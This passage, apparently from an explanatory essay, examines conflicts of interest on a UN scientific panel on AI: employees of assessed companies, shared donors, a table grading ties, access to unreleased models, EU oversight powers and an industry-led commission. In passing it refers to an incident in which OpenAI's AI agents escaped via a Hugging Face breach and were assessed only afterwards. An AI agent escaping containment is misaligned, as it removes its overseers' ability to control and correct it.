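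The company employees on the panel had conflicting stakes in this subject. Google and Meta compete with OpenAI, while Microsoft owned about 27% of it after the 2025 restructuring. But all three train AI agents, so the warning about training methods applied to their products too. A panel that was protecting the industry would more likely have blamed the incident only on OpenAI's poor security.

### Ties to AI funders

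Four days later, the British news outlet Byline Times published the investigation *UN Acknowledges 'Conflicts' of Interest After Byline Times Exposes AI Panel's Ties* (Ahmed, 2026), which reported that the panel had close ties to donors who had financed the AI companies it assessed. The UN acknowledged "conflicts" of interest, but that does not amount to admitting that anyone slanted a finding. The UN had required candidates to disclose their conflicts, so it must have expected some candidates to have them.

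One similar tie was already public. Bengio is co-president of LawZero, a non-profit that works on safer AI. Its early donors included Jaan Tallinn, who led Anthropic's first large funding round, and the foundation Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving), which gave OpenAI $30 million in 2017.

Such a tie is much weaker than a job at Google DeepMind. A useful way to grade ties is to ask how much the member could lose by criticising a company, and who could take it away:

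| Tie | Example | What the member could lose | Strength |
|---|---|---|---|
| Job at a company the panel assesses | Barral, Nickel, Tadesse | Salary, promotion and any shares | Strong |
| Founder of a smaller AI company | Román Orús of Multiverse Computing | Value of any stake, if rules raise the company's costs | Strong on those rules, weak on most other subjects |
| Research grant from an AI company | A university laboratory with a renewable grant | The next grant | Moderate, or strong if it pays most of the staff |
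| Donor who also financed an AI company | Bengio | Future donations, if the donor objects | Usually weak |
| Donor to the panel itself | Omidyar Network Fund | Nothing directly | Weak |

The order is only a rough guide because the amounts matter. If a critical report lowers an AI company's share price by 1%, a panel member who owns $2 million of its shares loses $20,000. A professor with no shares but a $200,000 yearly grant from the same company could lose ten times as much if the report offends the company. The professor's tie would then be stronger, but a list of shareholdings alone would omit it.

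A shared donor adds another step between the company and the expert. *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs* (Stan, 2026) links $40 billion a year of Coefficient Giving's future money to two stock-market listings. The foundation funds Redwood Research, a non-profit that investigated the Hugging Face breach and runs on a $36 million grant. If criticism of an AI company cut the foundation's income by 1%, and it reduced every grant in proportion, Redwood would lose $360,000. If the foundation disliked Redwood's work, Redwood could lose all $36 million. The donor's wishes therefore matter much more to the expert than the share price does.

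A foundation that funds AI safety research presumably wants to hear about dangers, so its money is unlikely to make experts more lenient. It is more likely to affect which dangers they study. Experts whose organisations depend on donors worried about catastrophe have a reason to find that subject important, and Tucker and colleagues' complaint about the panel's priorities is consistent with this. A shared donor is therefore a poor reason to dismiss the panel's warning about OpenAI's agents, though it gives more reason to ask why the panel chose that topic for its first brief. The incident had just happened, which was also an obvious justification for the choice.

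Tucker and colleagues' article offers a small test of how much a shared donor matters. It criticises the panel's reliance on money from the Omidyar Network, which has also funded the article's publisher, Tech Policy Press. The editors disclosed the tie and published the criticism anyway. Virginia Dignum, a co-author, had served on the UN body that recommended creating the panel.

The UN could manage most of these ties without removing any members. It could publish each person's employer, shares, grants and main donors, with rough amounts. Members who work for a company would not help draft findings about it or its direct rivals, while those with weaker ties would only have to disclose them. Applying the same rule to every tie would either leave the strong ones unmanaged or disqualify much of the field, because industry pays for so much AI research.

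### Knowledge of unreleased models

One benefit of excluding people with financial interests from writing the EU code was that its chairs could propose a costly duty without lowering the value of their own shares. Companies had to argue for changes, and some of those arguments became public. By contrast, the Homeland Security board, where company chiefs held most of the seats, produced only voluntary guidance. Much of this difference comes from the AI Act, though, because the chairs would have had far less influence without a law behind them.

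Because companies were kept out of the writing, the independent experts who did it knew little about unreleased models. They had to ask developers what those models could do and how the tests worked. This made the separate workshops more important and strengthened the case for giving companies privileged access elsewhere in the process.

Company employees on the UN panel do not solve this problem. They serve in a personal capacity and normally owe their employers confidentiality, so Barral cannot simply tell the other 39 members about an unreleased Google model. The panel gains general experience of how companies build and test AI, but it takes on an employee's conflict of interest and gets little of the inside knowledge that might justify it.

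Before the UN settled its rules, the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *UN Independent Scientific Panel on AI Input* (2025) proposed a structure that would make it easier for readers to tell a company's evidence from the experts' conclusions. One advisory council would represent large and small AI companies, another would represent civil society, and each working group could include up to three experts with industry ties. The UN did not adopt this structure.

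A legal right to information would help more than either arrangement. The final EU code requires signatories to send the AI Office a report on each model with systemic risk, and the Act lets the Commission demand documents and evaluate models itself. The EU also has a separate scientific panel to advise on enforcement. Under rules the European Commission (2025) adopted, its members should be independent of every AI provider. They can alert the AI Office to a danger, and the office can then require answers from the company. The UN panel has no such power, and in the Hugging Face case it could assess the agents only after they had escaped.

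### Influence outside the expert bodies

Companies excluded from one body can often join another. In July 2026, as the UN panel released its first report, Axios revealed that the UN and the ITU were convening an AI for Good Global Commission. Salesforce's chief executive, Marc Benioff, co-chairs it with President Paul Kagame of Rwanda. Common Dreams reported that the commission's members include Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, and Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark.

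Salesforce therefore has its chief scientist, Savarese, on the scientific panel and its chief executive leading the commission. The ITU helped review candidates for the panel, supplies staff to its secretariat and convenes the commission. The secretariat does not direct the panel's research, and the UN does not sign off on the panel's findings. But a government that dislikes those findings can turn to the commission for a second opinion from people who sell the technology.
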